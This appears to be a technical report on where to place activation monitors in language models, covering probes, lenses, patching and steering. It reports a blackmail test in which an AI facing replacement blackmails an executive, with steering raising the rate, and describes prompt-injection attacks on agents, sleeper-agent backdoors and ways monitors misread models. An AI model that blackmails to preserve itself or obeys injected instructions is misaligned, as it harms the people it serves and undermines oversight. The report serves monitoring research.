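# Choosing Which Layer of a Language Model to Monitor When What It Reads and What It Is About to Do Differ

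## What a layer holds, and how probes, lenses and interventions read it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one small piece at a time. To do this, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, in a series of steps called layers. An activation monitor reads those numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they match a pattern. Such monitors need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that, across many of its products, Anthropic runs such monitors on what its models read from outside tools. Whoever builds a monitor must choose which layer it reads. The choice matters because activations encode both the text the model has received and what the model is about to do, and the two can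 differ.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can operate software tools, to summarize the morning's email. A stranger has planted a line in one message telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to a given address, which security researchers call an indirect prompt injection. The agent reads the whole inbox and is about to ignore the line and write an ordinary summary. An alarm for hostile content should fire because the line is present, but an alarm for hijacked behavior should stay silent because the agent isn't about to follow it. Both alarms should fire in a case Kale and Vishwanath recount, in which an attacker obtained internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending it a single malicious email, with no click needed from the user.

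Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained simple classifiers to detect injections from a model's activations. They ran eight open models through AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with a bank, an office, a chat service and a travel agency. They labeled each moment before the agent acted by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. The classifiers scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on AUROC (explained below), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an attacking program rewrote injections until they succeeded, the classifiers scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B without retraining. The agents obeyed many of the attacks, with Qwen3.5-27B following 34.6 percent of them on a set of difficult tasks, but the signal is present whether or not the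 agent obeys. In the six models that Kale and Vishwanath tested, agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30 percent of runs under one standard attack, so even a perfect detector of injected text would poorly predict what the agent does.

### Content and intent

*Input content* is what a model represents about the text it has received, such as a user's anger, a request's harmfulness or the presence of a prompt injection. *Behavioral intent* is the internal state that causes what the model is about to output or do. The term does not imply consciousness, wishes or plans. A state counts as intent if changing it would change the output, but not if it merely predicts the output, however accurately.

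Content often feeds into intent. A prompt injection succeeds because the model represents the planted line and later computation acts on it. Content and intent can be distinguished when the same text leads to different behavior, or when different texts lead to the same behavior.

Two of Dong and colleagues' results suggest that their classifiers read content. When they fed Qwen3-8B transcripts produced by other agents, the classifier for Qwen3-8B's activations detected injections about as well as each agent's own classifier did. Classifiers also reached 0.964 and 0.945 on two models that had not yet gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

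The opposite case, in which a model reads harmless text and then behaves harmfully, occurs in "sleeper agents", which researchers train to misbehave on a cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes one that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a dangerous policy when it gives 2024. The string "2024" is not hostile, so an alarm for hostile content has nothing to detect.

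Intent also has a time at which it forms. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the step at which the agent first reads an injection, then reran the rest of each episode several times. Let p(s) be the share of reruns from starting point s in which the agent complies, and let y be the overall compliance rate. The part of the outcome already fixed at reading time is

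V = Var[p(s)] / (y(1 − y)).

V is 1 if half the starting points always lead to compliance and half never do, and 0 if every starting point leads to compliance in half of its reruns. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model answered directly and 0.62 when it wrote out its reasoning before acting. A monitor that reads only the state at the starting point, at any layer, can account for at most this share of the variance, because the rest depends on what the agent generates afterwards. In the banking tasks, the first 30 percent of the reasoning determined 0.36 of the remaining variance, and the first 70 percent determined 0.62.

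The share also differs between models, at 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.25 for SmolLM3-3B, both without reasoning. Jia and colleagues also distinguish noticing an injection from deciding whether to follow it, since models discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they complied and nearly half of those where they resisted.

### The residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of the transformer, the standard design of language models, in which this running sum is the central object. Its name is the residual stream. For one token position, the update at layer ℓ is

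h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

The attention part brings in information from the current token and all earlier ones. The MLP part, a small network, works only on the current position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of weights, converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

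We can follow the email example with a toy stream that has three numbers and four layers, read at the last token before the reply. The first number records whether an injection is present. The second pushes toward forwarding the statement when it is positive and toward summarizing when it is negative. The third records which token is at that position.

| Layer | Vector the layer adds | Stream afterwards |
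|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, −2, 0) | (2, −1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | (2, −2, 1) |

Layer 1 copies information about the injection from the email's tokens. Layer 2 shifts the stream toward obeying the injection, and layers 3 and 4 reverse that shift. The first number stays at 2 through all the later layers, so a classifier that reads it can detect the injection as easily after layer 4 as after layer 1, even though by layer 4 the model is very likely to write a summary. In a real model the stream has thousands of dimensions, and a concept usually corresponds to a direction that mixes many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

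Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so earlier content remains unless a later layer writes the opposite vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) infers that any component can influence any later one, even one many layers away, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that attention can retrieve information written at another token many layers earlier. But according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), each component reads from and writes to only certain subspaces of the stream, and one component affects another when the subspaces the first writes to line up with those the second reads from.

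The idea that early layers hold the input and late layers hold the output is therefore a hypothesis to test in each model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, offers some evidence for it. The paper decoded the stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into words at each layer and found that in the last few layers the readout switches from intermediate ideas to the next token, though a readout in words covers only part of the stream.

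For classifiers that detect injected text, the best layer follows a less regular pattern across models. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the most accurate layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, a depth fraction (layer number divided by total layers) of 0.06. It was 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B (0.28) and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2 (0.49), and accuracy peaked later still in four other models. The best layer can also be only slightly better than the rest. Kale and Vishwanath found that their probes scored near 1.0 at most layers on held-out training data, so they chose the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score. Models can also carry the user's mood and the mood of the coming reply at different depths, as the section on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes.

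### Read positions

Each token has its own stream, so a monitor needs a read position (the token or tokens at which it reads) as well as a layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at a given token uses only that token and the ones before it. The stream at the last token of a user's message therefore can't contain information from later text. Chat models then insert a few formatting tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the first token of the reply is predicted from the stream at the last of these. If two layers are read at different positions, a difference between them could come from the layer, the position or both.

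Dong and colleagues read the stream just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When they compared positions in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the injection signal was strongest and most consistent near that marker. It could persist after the model's reasoning but weakened once the model had generated its tool call.

The layout of the prompt can also produce a misleading result. Jia and colleagues applied a classifier at successive positions in the text an agent receives. In the usual layout of the banking tasks, the injection ended 96 percent of the way through, and the classifier came close to its best score only at the very end. When they moved the description of the agent's tools to after the newest message, the injection ended 26 percent of the way through and the classifier's score leveled off 30 percent of the way through. The apparent long early warning came entirely from moving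 the tool description.

Further along, in the first 20 percent of the agent's reasoning, classifiers on the activations also did no better than classifiers that counted words in the text. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.03.

### AUROC

Most experiments in this field report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a detector might score three emails with injections at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The positive email therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

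The measure doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector misses one injection and raises one false alarm. In practice, a detector that ranks examples well can raise far more false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. Conventionally trained probes ranked the attack above its twin with a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications included in their training, but they flagged 80 percent of the twins at the default threshold.

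An AUROC below 0.5 is also informative, since a score of 0 means that the ranking is perfectly reversed. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They scored classifiers only on questions where the two answers differ, so a score of 1 means that the classifier tracks the correct answer and 0 means that it tracks Bob's wrong one. Classifiers trained only on Alice prompts still tracked the correct answer on Bob prompts, where the model's output was wrong.

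Pooling examples can hide the same distinction. A detector may earn a high AUROC by recognizing which situations are dangerous, even if it cannot tell which runs in a given situation will go wrong. Jia and colleagues separate these abilities by comparing only runs that start from an identical state. A monitor that reads only that state gives all those runs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. GPT-4o, reading the first 30 percent of an agent's written reasoning in the banking tasks, scored 0.58 on pooled runs and 0.52 among runs from the same state. DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking switched on scored 0.76 and 0.74, so most of its success came from predicting how individual runs would turn out.

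### Linear probes

The classifiers so far have nearly all been linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects texts with labels, runs the model on them, stores the stream at one layer and read position, and fits a direction w and an offset b. In logistic regression the probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label, 1 or 0. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples and repeats the procedure at every layer. It needs little data: Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 on unseen attacks, tasks and instructions with 256 training examples. Random directions, which make a useful baseline, averaged between 0.46 and 0.59 across their models.

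A simpler version skips the fitting. It takes the mean stream of the positive examples, subtracts the mean stream of the negative ones, and scores a new example by its product with the difference:

u = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0), score = u·h.

The toy stream shows that what a probe measures depends on its training examples. If the agent ignores every injection in the training set, the positives end at (2, −2, 1) and the negatives at (0, −2, 1). The difference is (2, 0, 0), so the probe measures only content. If the agent instead obeys the injection in every positive example, the positives end at (2, 2, 1) and the difference is (2, 4, 0), a blend of content and intent. This second probe gives a score of 12 to an injection that the agent obeys, −4 to one that it ignores, and 8 to a harmless email whose owner wanted the statement forwarded. With an alarm threshold of 2, halfway between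 the two training groups, the harmless request raises an alarm. The probe would still separate the two groups perfectly on test data like its training data. A crossed test set, which includes all four combinations of content and behavior, exposes the blend, and the procedure later in the report relies on one.

High accuracy shows that a linear readout can extract the information from the stream, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a stream can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. They also cite a further check, the control task, in which a researcher assigns labels at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. If those accuracies are 0.95 and 0.90, the high score on the real task mostly reflects the probe's capacity to memorize. Low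 accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the stream may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

Labels can also correlate with something other than the intended concept. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers about the conversation, such as the position in it and the lengths of the texts, without access to the model. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for injection probes. Ordinary probes flagged 98 percent of harmless notices that were formatted like an attack. After the researchers added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the probes flagged 17 percent of new twins and 11 percent of new look-alikes in familiar applications.

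A probe can detect the sleeper agent's dangerous mode very well without establishing what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a probe whose direction came only from the difference between activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and the same question answered no. It detected the dangerous mode with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. That is excellent performance for an alarm, but in this model the trigger and the dangerous policy occur together, and activations from the dangerous and normal modes lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The result is therefore equally consistent with a probe that reads intent and one that reads the trigger.

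### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, and the logit lens does without them. It takes the stream at an intermediate layer and treats it as though it were the final one. The true logits depend on the current stream plus everything that later layers add:

logits = norm(h(ℓ) + later updates) · U,

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is a rescaling step that the model applies before it. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

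logit lens(ℓ) = norm(h(ℓ)) · U.

In the toy model, let U give "forward" a score equal to the second number and "summarize" the negative of that score, and leave out the rescaling. After layer 1 both words score 0, so each has probability 0.50. The probability of "forward" is then 0.88 after layer 2, 0.12 after layer 3 and 0.02 after layer 4. Layer 3 is the onset layer, the first at which the lens shows the eventual answer, "summarize", as more probable than the alternative.

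The first number never appears in these readings because U gives it no weight. A lens user would see no trace of the injection at any layer, though the stream carries it at full strength from layer 1 on. Real models can hold plenty of such information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of early layers that store positional information at right angles to the unembedding matrix. The logit lens shows only what lines up with output tokens, so it is better suited to reading intent about the next word than to reading content.

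Even there it can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may displace a token that ranks first at layer 10, as happens to "forward" after layer 2 of the toy. The next token may also reveal little about the action, because a reply that begins with "Sure" or "I" can still end in either compliance or refusal.

### The tuned lens

Layers can also store the same feature in different coordinates, and the logit lens then misreads them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer, a matrix A(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ):

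tuned lens(ℓ) = logit lens applied to A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ).

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) so that the lens reproduces the model's final output distribution. With p for the final distribution and q(ℓ) for the one that the lens produces, the objective is to minimize the average over many texts of

KL(p ‖ q(ℓ)) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(ℓ)(v) ),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v. The quantity is zero when the two distributions agree. In the toy model, a lens that gives 0.50 to each word after layer 1, when the final output gives 0.02 and 0.98, has a KL of about 0.60.

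This objective determines what the lens shows. Suppose the toy agent ignores injections in most of the training texts. The first number is then a good clue to the final word, and the correction for layer 1 will learn to turn "injection present" into "summarize". The lens will then show "summarize" at layer 1, before any layer has pushed toward it, even on the rare email where the agent later obeys the injection. A tuned lens forecasts the output from everything in the stream, including content, so its forecast can be right before the intent exists.

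The 2023 tests used models from that time, and the logit lens often failed on them. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and at most layers its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, its top prediction was often just the input token. The tuned lens had much lower bias on GPT-Neo and made better predictions on both models. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relied on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased directions one at a time and measured the effect on the lens and on the model's own output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, which is good evidence that the lens and the model use the same features on ordinary text, where content and behavior rarely differ.

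They also tried the lens as an injection detector. On Pythia 12B, an outlier detector that followed the lens's predictions across all layers scored a perfect 1.00 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The injection cut the model's accuracy there from 67.1 percent to zero. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell only from 95.5 to 62.6 percent, and the detector scored 0.64. A forecast of the output should behave roughly this way, giving the clearest signal where the attack changes the answer. A simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle layer's activations were, did as well or better on most of the nine tasks.

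Later work found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens varies by setting. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found in 2024 that the tuned lens also does better on Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested both lenses on a 12-layer model. The tuned lens's top token was correct 16.2 percent of the time at layer 5, against 8.6 percent for the logit lens. The gap narrowed to 37.3 against 34.4 percent at layer 10, and both lenses scored 39.0 percent at the last layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other in a small check on yes-or-no questions and saw little change in its results. On the parts of the stream that represent images, *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens gained at most 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language and vision models and did worse than the logit lens in the other three.

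Studies disagree most sharply about the middle layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes a phrase with the word "worst". The logit lens revealed the computation only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens revealed it about six layers earlier, including a unit at layer 5 that decoded to "opposite", an intermediate step that the output never mentions. By contrast, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer, which makes it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation. The first study decoded what single units write and the second decoded the whole residual stream, which may explain part of the difference. When an answer appears early under a tuned lens, that layer may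 be where the answer forms or only where it becomes predictable.

The same Anthropic paper proposes a third lens, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the learned correction with the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final stream, at the same token and all later ones. The lens produces a list of words that the current state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, so it can show content that the next token does not reveal. For example, on one set of suspicious search results, it decoded Sonnet 4.5's middle layers to words that flagged a prompt injection. However, the lens works one token at a time, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the part of the stream it describes never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) raises the more basic concern that an average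 over many contexts may not resemble the effect in any one of them.

### Activation patching and steering

Probes and lenses only observe a state, so a researcher has to change the state to establish that it is a cause and can therefore be called intent. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the residual stream at one layer and position, then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites the stream there with the stored copy. If the second run's output moves toward the first run's, the copied vector carried a cause of the difference between them.

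A whole vector carries everything, content and intent together. A narrower patch copies only the part that lies along a probe's direction. With u scaled to length 1, h for the run under test and h′ for the stored one, the patched stream is

h + ((h′ − h)·u) u.

In the toy model, the stored stream after layer 4 is (2, 2, 1) in a run where the agent obeys the injection. Patching its second number into the run that ignores the injection changes the reply from a summary to forwarding. Patching in only the first number from a run on an inbox without an injection, (0, −2, 1), removes the injection signal but leaves the reply unchanged. The first number has no further effect at that depth, even though a probe reads it perfectly. The same patch after layer 1 might well have mattered, because layers 2 to 4 could still respond to it. A patching result therefore applies to one layer, one component and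 one token position, and Barez and colleagues caution that these choices can confound the analysis.

Steering needs no second run. It adds a direction v to the stream with a chosen strength α:

h ← h + αv.

A common choice for v is the difference of means, the vector u that also serves as the simpler kind of linear probe. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose computed such vectors for seven behaviors from pairs of multiple-choice answers and multiplied them by factors between −3 and 3. The vectors had the greatest effect at the middle layers in every model they tested. In the smaller models the effects were modest, with a behavior's probability shifting by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b and 0.2 in BTLM-3b. Several behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed.

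Successful steering shows that a direction can change behavior, but not that the model uses that direction without intervention, and a large α can push the residual stream to values that no real text produces. A direction that identifies a concept can also consist mostly of parts with little influence on the output in question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits vectors for concepts such as a sport or a country into a part that the Jacobian lens could describe, about 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another along the small part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder at equal strength. This is one reason the best layer for reading a concept need not be the best for steering it, a gap that a later section measures.

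### When an intervention changes nothing

Erasure is the mirror image of steering. It removes from the stream whatever lies along a probe's direction w:

h ← h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the behavior then degrades, the information probably contributed to it, provided that the erasure did not damage other concepts. If the behavior does not change, Barez and colleagues argue that the model may still use the information at that layer, because the stream may hold a second copy in another direction, or the computation may take another route.

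Later layers can also offset the effect of an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one attention layer, another compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is an opposition that was present all along. They varied the strength λ of a signal from 1 (untouched) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much a later component r contributed to the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. The contribution followed a straight line,

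E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Suppose a signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the score falls by only 2 and the signal looks half as important as it is. If the counterweight canceled the signal completely, the score would not fall at all. Across four models, 68 of 81 later components followed the line reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected components that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold for models in general, and most of their evidence comes from this one task.

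An intervention that changes the model's behavior is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If a patch along one direction at layer 12 turns a refusal into compliance, layer 12 carries a cause of the refusal. If the patch changes nothing, the cause may lie at another layer or token, the residual stream may hold a second copy of it, or later layers may have compensated for the patch. Researchers can distinguish these cases by patching several layers or positions together and by comparing what later components contribute in the patched and normal runs.

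## Emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5: the user's mood and the coming reply

A frightened user often needs a calm answer, so the emotion in a prompt can differ from the emotion in the reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied both in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic, where they did the research. They concluded that early-middle layers mostly represent the emotion of the text at hand, while middle-late layers represent the emotion relevant to the words the model will write next. They use the term "functional emotions" for internal states that influence behavior as an emotion would in a person, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

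### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a car towed from its owner's driveway, making 205,200 stories in all. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey desperation, for example, through actions, dialogue and bodily signs. They ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They then averaged it over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, because the emotion should be apparent by that point.

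At each layer, the vector for an emotion is the average activation over that emotion's stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. Such a vector can also respond to features of text that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which its activations varied most, keeping enough to cover half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. For example, if an emotion vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies along (0, 1), the cleaned vector is (3, 0). This step smoothed out some fluctuation from token to token, but the main findings held without it.

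Each vector works as a linear probe. Projecting the residual stream at a token onto the "sad" vector gives the "sad" reading there. Under the logit lens, the vectors mostly favored words that fit their emotions. The "desperate" vector raised the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "guilty" vector raised those of "conscience" and "shame".

Most of the analyses use a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The paper doesn't give the layer's number or the total number of layers. The researchers chose this depth because their experiments on different layers suggested that those near it represent, in abstract form, the emotion that influences the model's next tokens.

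### Four prompts followed through the layers

In one experiment, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been really "hard" lately, or really "good". Both versions continue with the same sentence about a big anniversary party with friends and live music. At "hard" or "good", the "happy" probe's values differ most between versions in the early layers. Over the party sentence, the difference nearly disappears in the early layers but remains in the late layers. The paper's text calls this late-layer difference substantial, but the figure's caption describes a peak at "throwing" followed by low levels. At the last token before the reply, the "happy" value is again much higher in the "good" version.

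In another prompt, a cheerful user who feels "really great" has just taken Tylenol for pain and wants help getting more. The dose is either a safe 1000 mg or a life-threatening 8000 mg, so the two versions differ by one digit. The early layers show no clear systematic difference at that digit. In later layers, the "terrified" probe rises for the larger dose, most sharply at the last token before the reply. The user isn't frightened, so the probe cannot be tracking the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as the model's assessment of the situation. In this report's terms, that assessment is input content because it concerns what the text means, even though it appears only in later layers.

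To test negation, the researchers compared a user who is feeling an emotion with one who is not. At the emotion word, early layers respond similarly to both versions, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version has dropped to near zero. At the word "now", which ends the user's statement, the early layers already distinguish the two. At the last token before the reply, both the emotion and the distinction appear only in later layers. A claim about what early layers represent therefore needs to specify the token.

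The last experiment used 16 scenarios that describe two people with different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the matching probes are active from the early layers onward. At a later reference to one person, such as "her" for a calm friend, the probe reading for that person's emotion starts low and rises in later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The pronoun has no emotional tone, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

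Sofroniew and colleagues call the early-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action". On their account, the earliest layers register the emotional tone of individual words regardless of context. The sensory layers represent the emotion of the current phrase, and the action layers represent the emotion of the phrase the model is predicting. Their written results mostly compare early layers with late ones, so they give little evidence of where in the middle layers the change from sensory to action happens.

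These experiments give stronger evidence for a shift from single words to context than for a shift from reading to acting. The 8000 mg Tylenol prompt is more dangerous than the 1000 mg prompt, but it also calls for a more worried reply. A high "terrified" reading before the reply could therefore reflect the danger, preparation for a worried reply, or both. The party prompt has the same ambiguity. In the person experiment, the late layers retrieve a friend's emotion, which is plainly part of what the model read. The party and Tylenol results also each come from a single pair of prompts.

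### The last token before the reply

The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. One user is nervous about AI, another has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency, and a third is unconcerned about weeks of chest pain. The researchers read the probes at a period near the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The readings at the two tokens were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The "loving" reading was higher at the colon than at the period in all eight cases.

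The model then wrote 20 tokens in response to each prompt, and the researchers averaged the probe readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with this average at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for readings at the user's period. Squaring these correlations shows that readings at the colon account for about 76 percent of the variance in the reply's average, and readings at the period for about 35 percent.

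This comparison changes the token and keeps the depth at about two-thirds, unlike the layer experiments, which change the depth at a given token. The gap between 0.87 and 0.59 is therefore an effect of position. Part of the gap arises because each of the eight messages ends with the question "What do you think?" after the period, so the stream at the period contains nothing about the question or about the user's turn having ended.

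Taken together, the experiments suggest the following pattern for Sonnet 4.5.

| Read position | Early layers | Middle-late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the user's message | Emotional tone of the word or nearby words | Emotional meaning in context, such as the danger of a dose |
| Last token before the reply | Little emotional content | An emotion that carries over into the reply |

Monitoring a late layer is therefore not enough to isolate intent, because on the user's words that layer can still represent the user's situation. A monitor for the reply's emotion also needs to read the layer at the point where the reply begins. The next section describes a similar difference between token positions for harm and refusal.

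The 0.87 correlation has weaknesses as a measure of intent. The researchers measured the reply's emotion with the same probes, and an independent reader or classifier might judge it differently. A probe that tends to read high throughout the Assistant's turn, as "loving" may, raises the correlation without helping to predict any particular reply. The test was also small, with eight prompts and 20 tokens. The paper does not report the correlation for each layer, so it is unclear whether an early layer at the colon predicts the reply any worse.

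A comparison of two versions of Sonnet 4.5 partly fills that gap. Anthropic's researchers gave the same prompts to the finished model and to the base model, the version before post-training, and took emotion readings from both at the colon. The two models often reply differently. For example, when a user calls the model basically perfect, the base model writes that it is flattered, while the finished model writes that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable". The difference between their emotion readings grows from the early layers to the middle-late ones. Because both models read the same prompts, this is some evidence that the later layers represent the tone of the planned reply. But post-training could also have changed how the model interprets the prompts. The researchers also assumed that vectors from the finished model keep their meaning in the base model.

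### The present speaker and the other speaker

Even at one layer and one token, the residual stream can represent two speakers' emotions in different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. They then computed vectors for both speakers' emotions, once on the human's turns and once on the Assistant's.

The vector for the Assistant's anger on its own turns closely resembled the one for the human's anger on the human's turns. The researchers call these present-speaker vectors. The vectors for the human's anger on the Assistant's turns and the Assistant's anger on the human's turns also resembled each other, and these are called other-speaker vectors. The two kinds are nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The same pattern appeared when generic character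 names replaced "Human" and "Assistant", so the model seems to track who is speaking instead of reserving a direction for itself.

The story-based vectors align mostly with the present-speaker vectors. A monitor that uses the story-based "angry" vector while the model is replying will therefore largely detect anger in the reply, and it may miss an angry user whom the model is answering calmly. To detect the user's anger from the reply's tokens, the monitor would need an other-speaker vector.

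The other-speaker vectors also carry part of the response to the other speaker's emotion. When the researchers gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude" and steered it with the present-speaker vector for "afraid", it asked for help. When they used the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it reassured the user. Steering toward an angry other speaker produced an apology. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A vector that a builder labels "user is angry" may therefore both represent the user's anger and push the model toward placating the user. However, many of the steered replies were garbled, and the similarities may partly reflect which pairings of emotions were easiest for the model to write.

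### Steering what the model prefers

The researchers also steered Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion vectors to test whether the vectors affect its behavior. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, ranging from explaining science to helping someone defraud elderly people. Its choices determined each activity's Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. An activity's score correlated with the "blissful" reading on the words describing it at r = 0.71, and with the "hostile" reading at r = −0.74.

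The researchers then steered half of the activities, adding a vector only on the tokens that described them, and compared their new scores with the old ones. They used a strength of 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer. Steering with "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77 percent after "blissful" steering and 15 percent after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation between each emotion and preference (r = 0.85).

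An appendix repeats both measurements at different layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlation with preference hardly changed with depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Choosing a layer by its correlation would therefore not have shown where the state influences the choice. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention in the middle layers may retrieve emotion information from each option's tokens, which then influences the choice. A later section covers this difference between reading and steering, including for emotion in multimodal models.

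This result also complicates the division into sensory and action layers. The emotion that influences the choice is in the middle layers, on tokens of the user's message, and describes an option the user has offered. The model uses this content to choose, so changing it changes the behavior. Strong steering can distort the content. Steered toward "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it lost track of the topic and wrote about spreading happiness. Some of the change in Elo scores may therefore come from the model misreading the options.

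### Steering blackmail

The blackmail test puts Sonnet 4.5 in the role of Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot because the final model is so aware of being tested that it doesn't blackmail anyone in this scenario.

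| Steering (strength 0.05) | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

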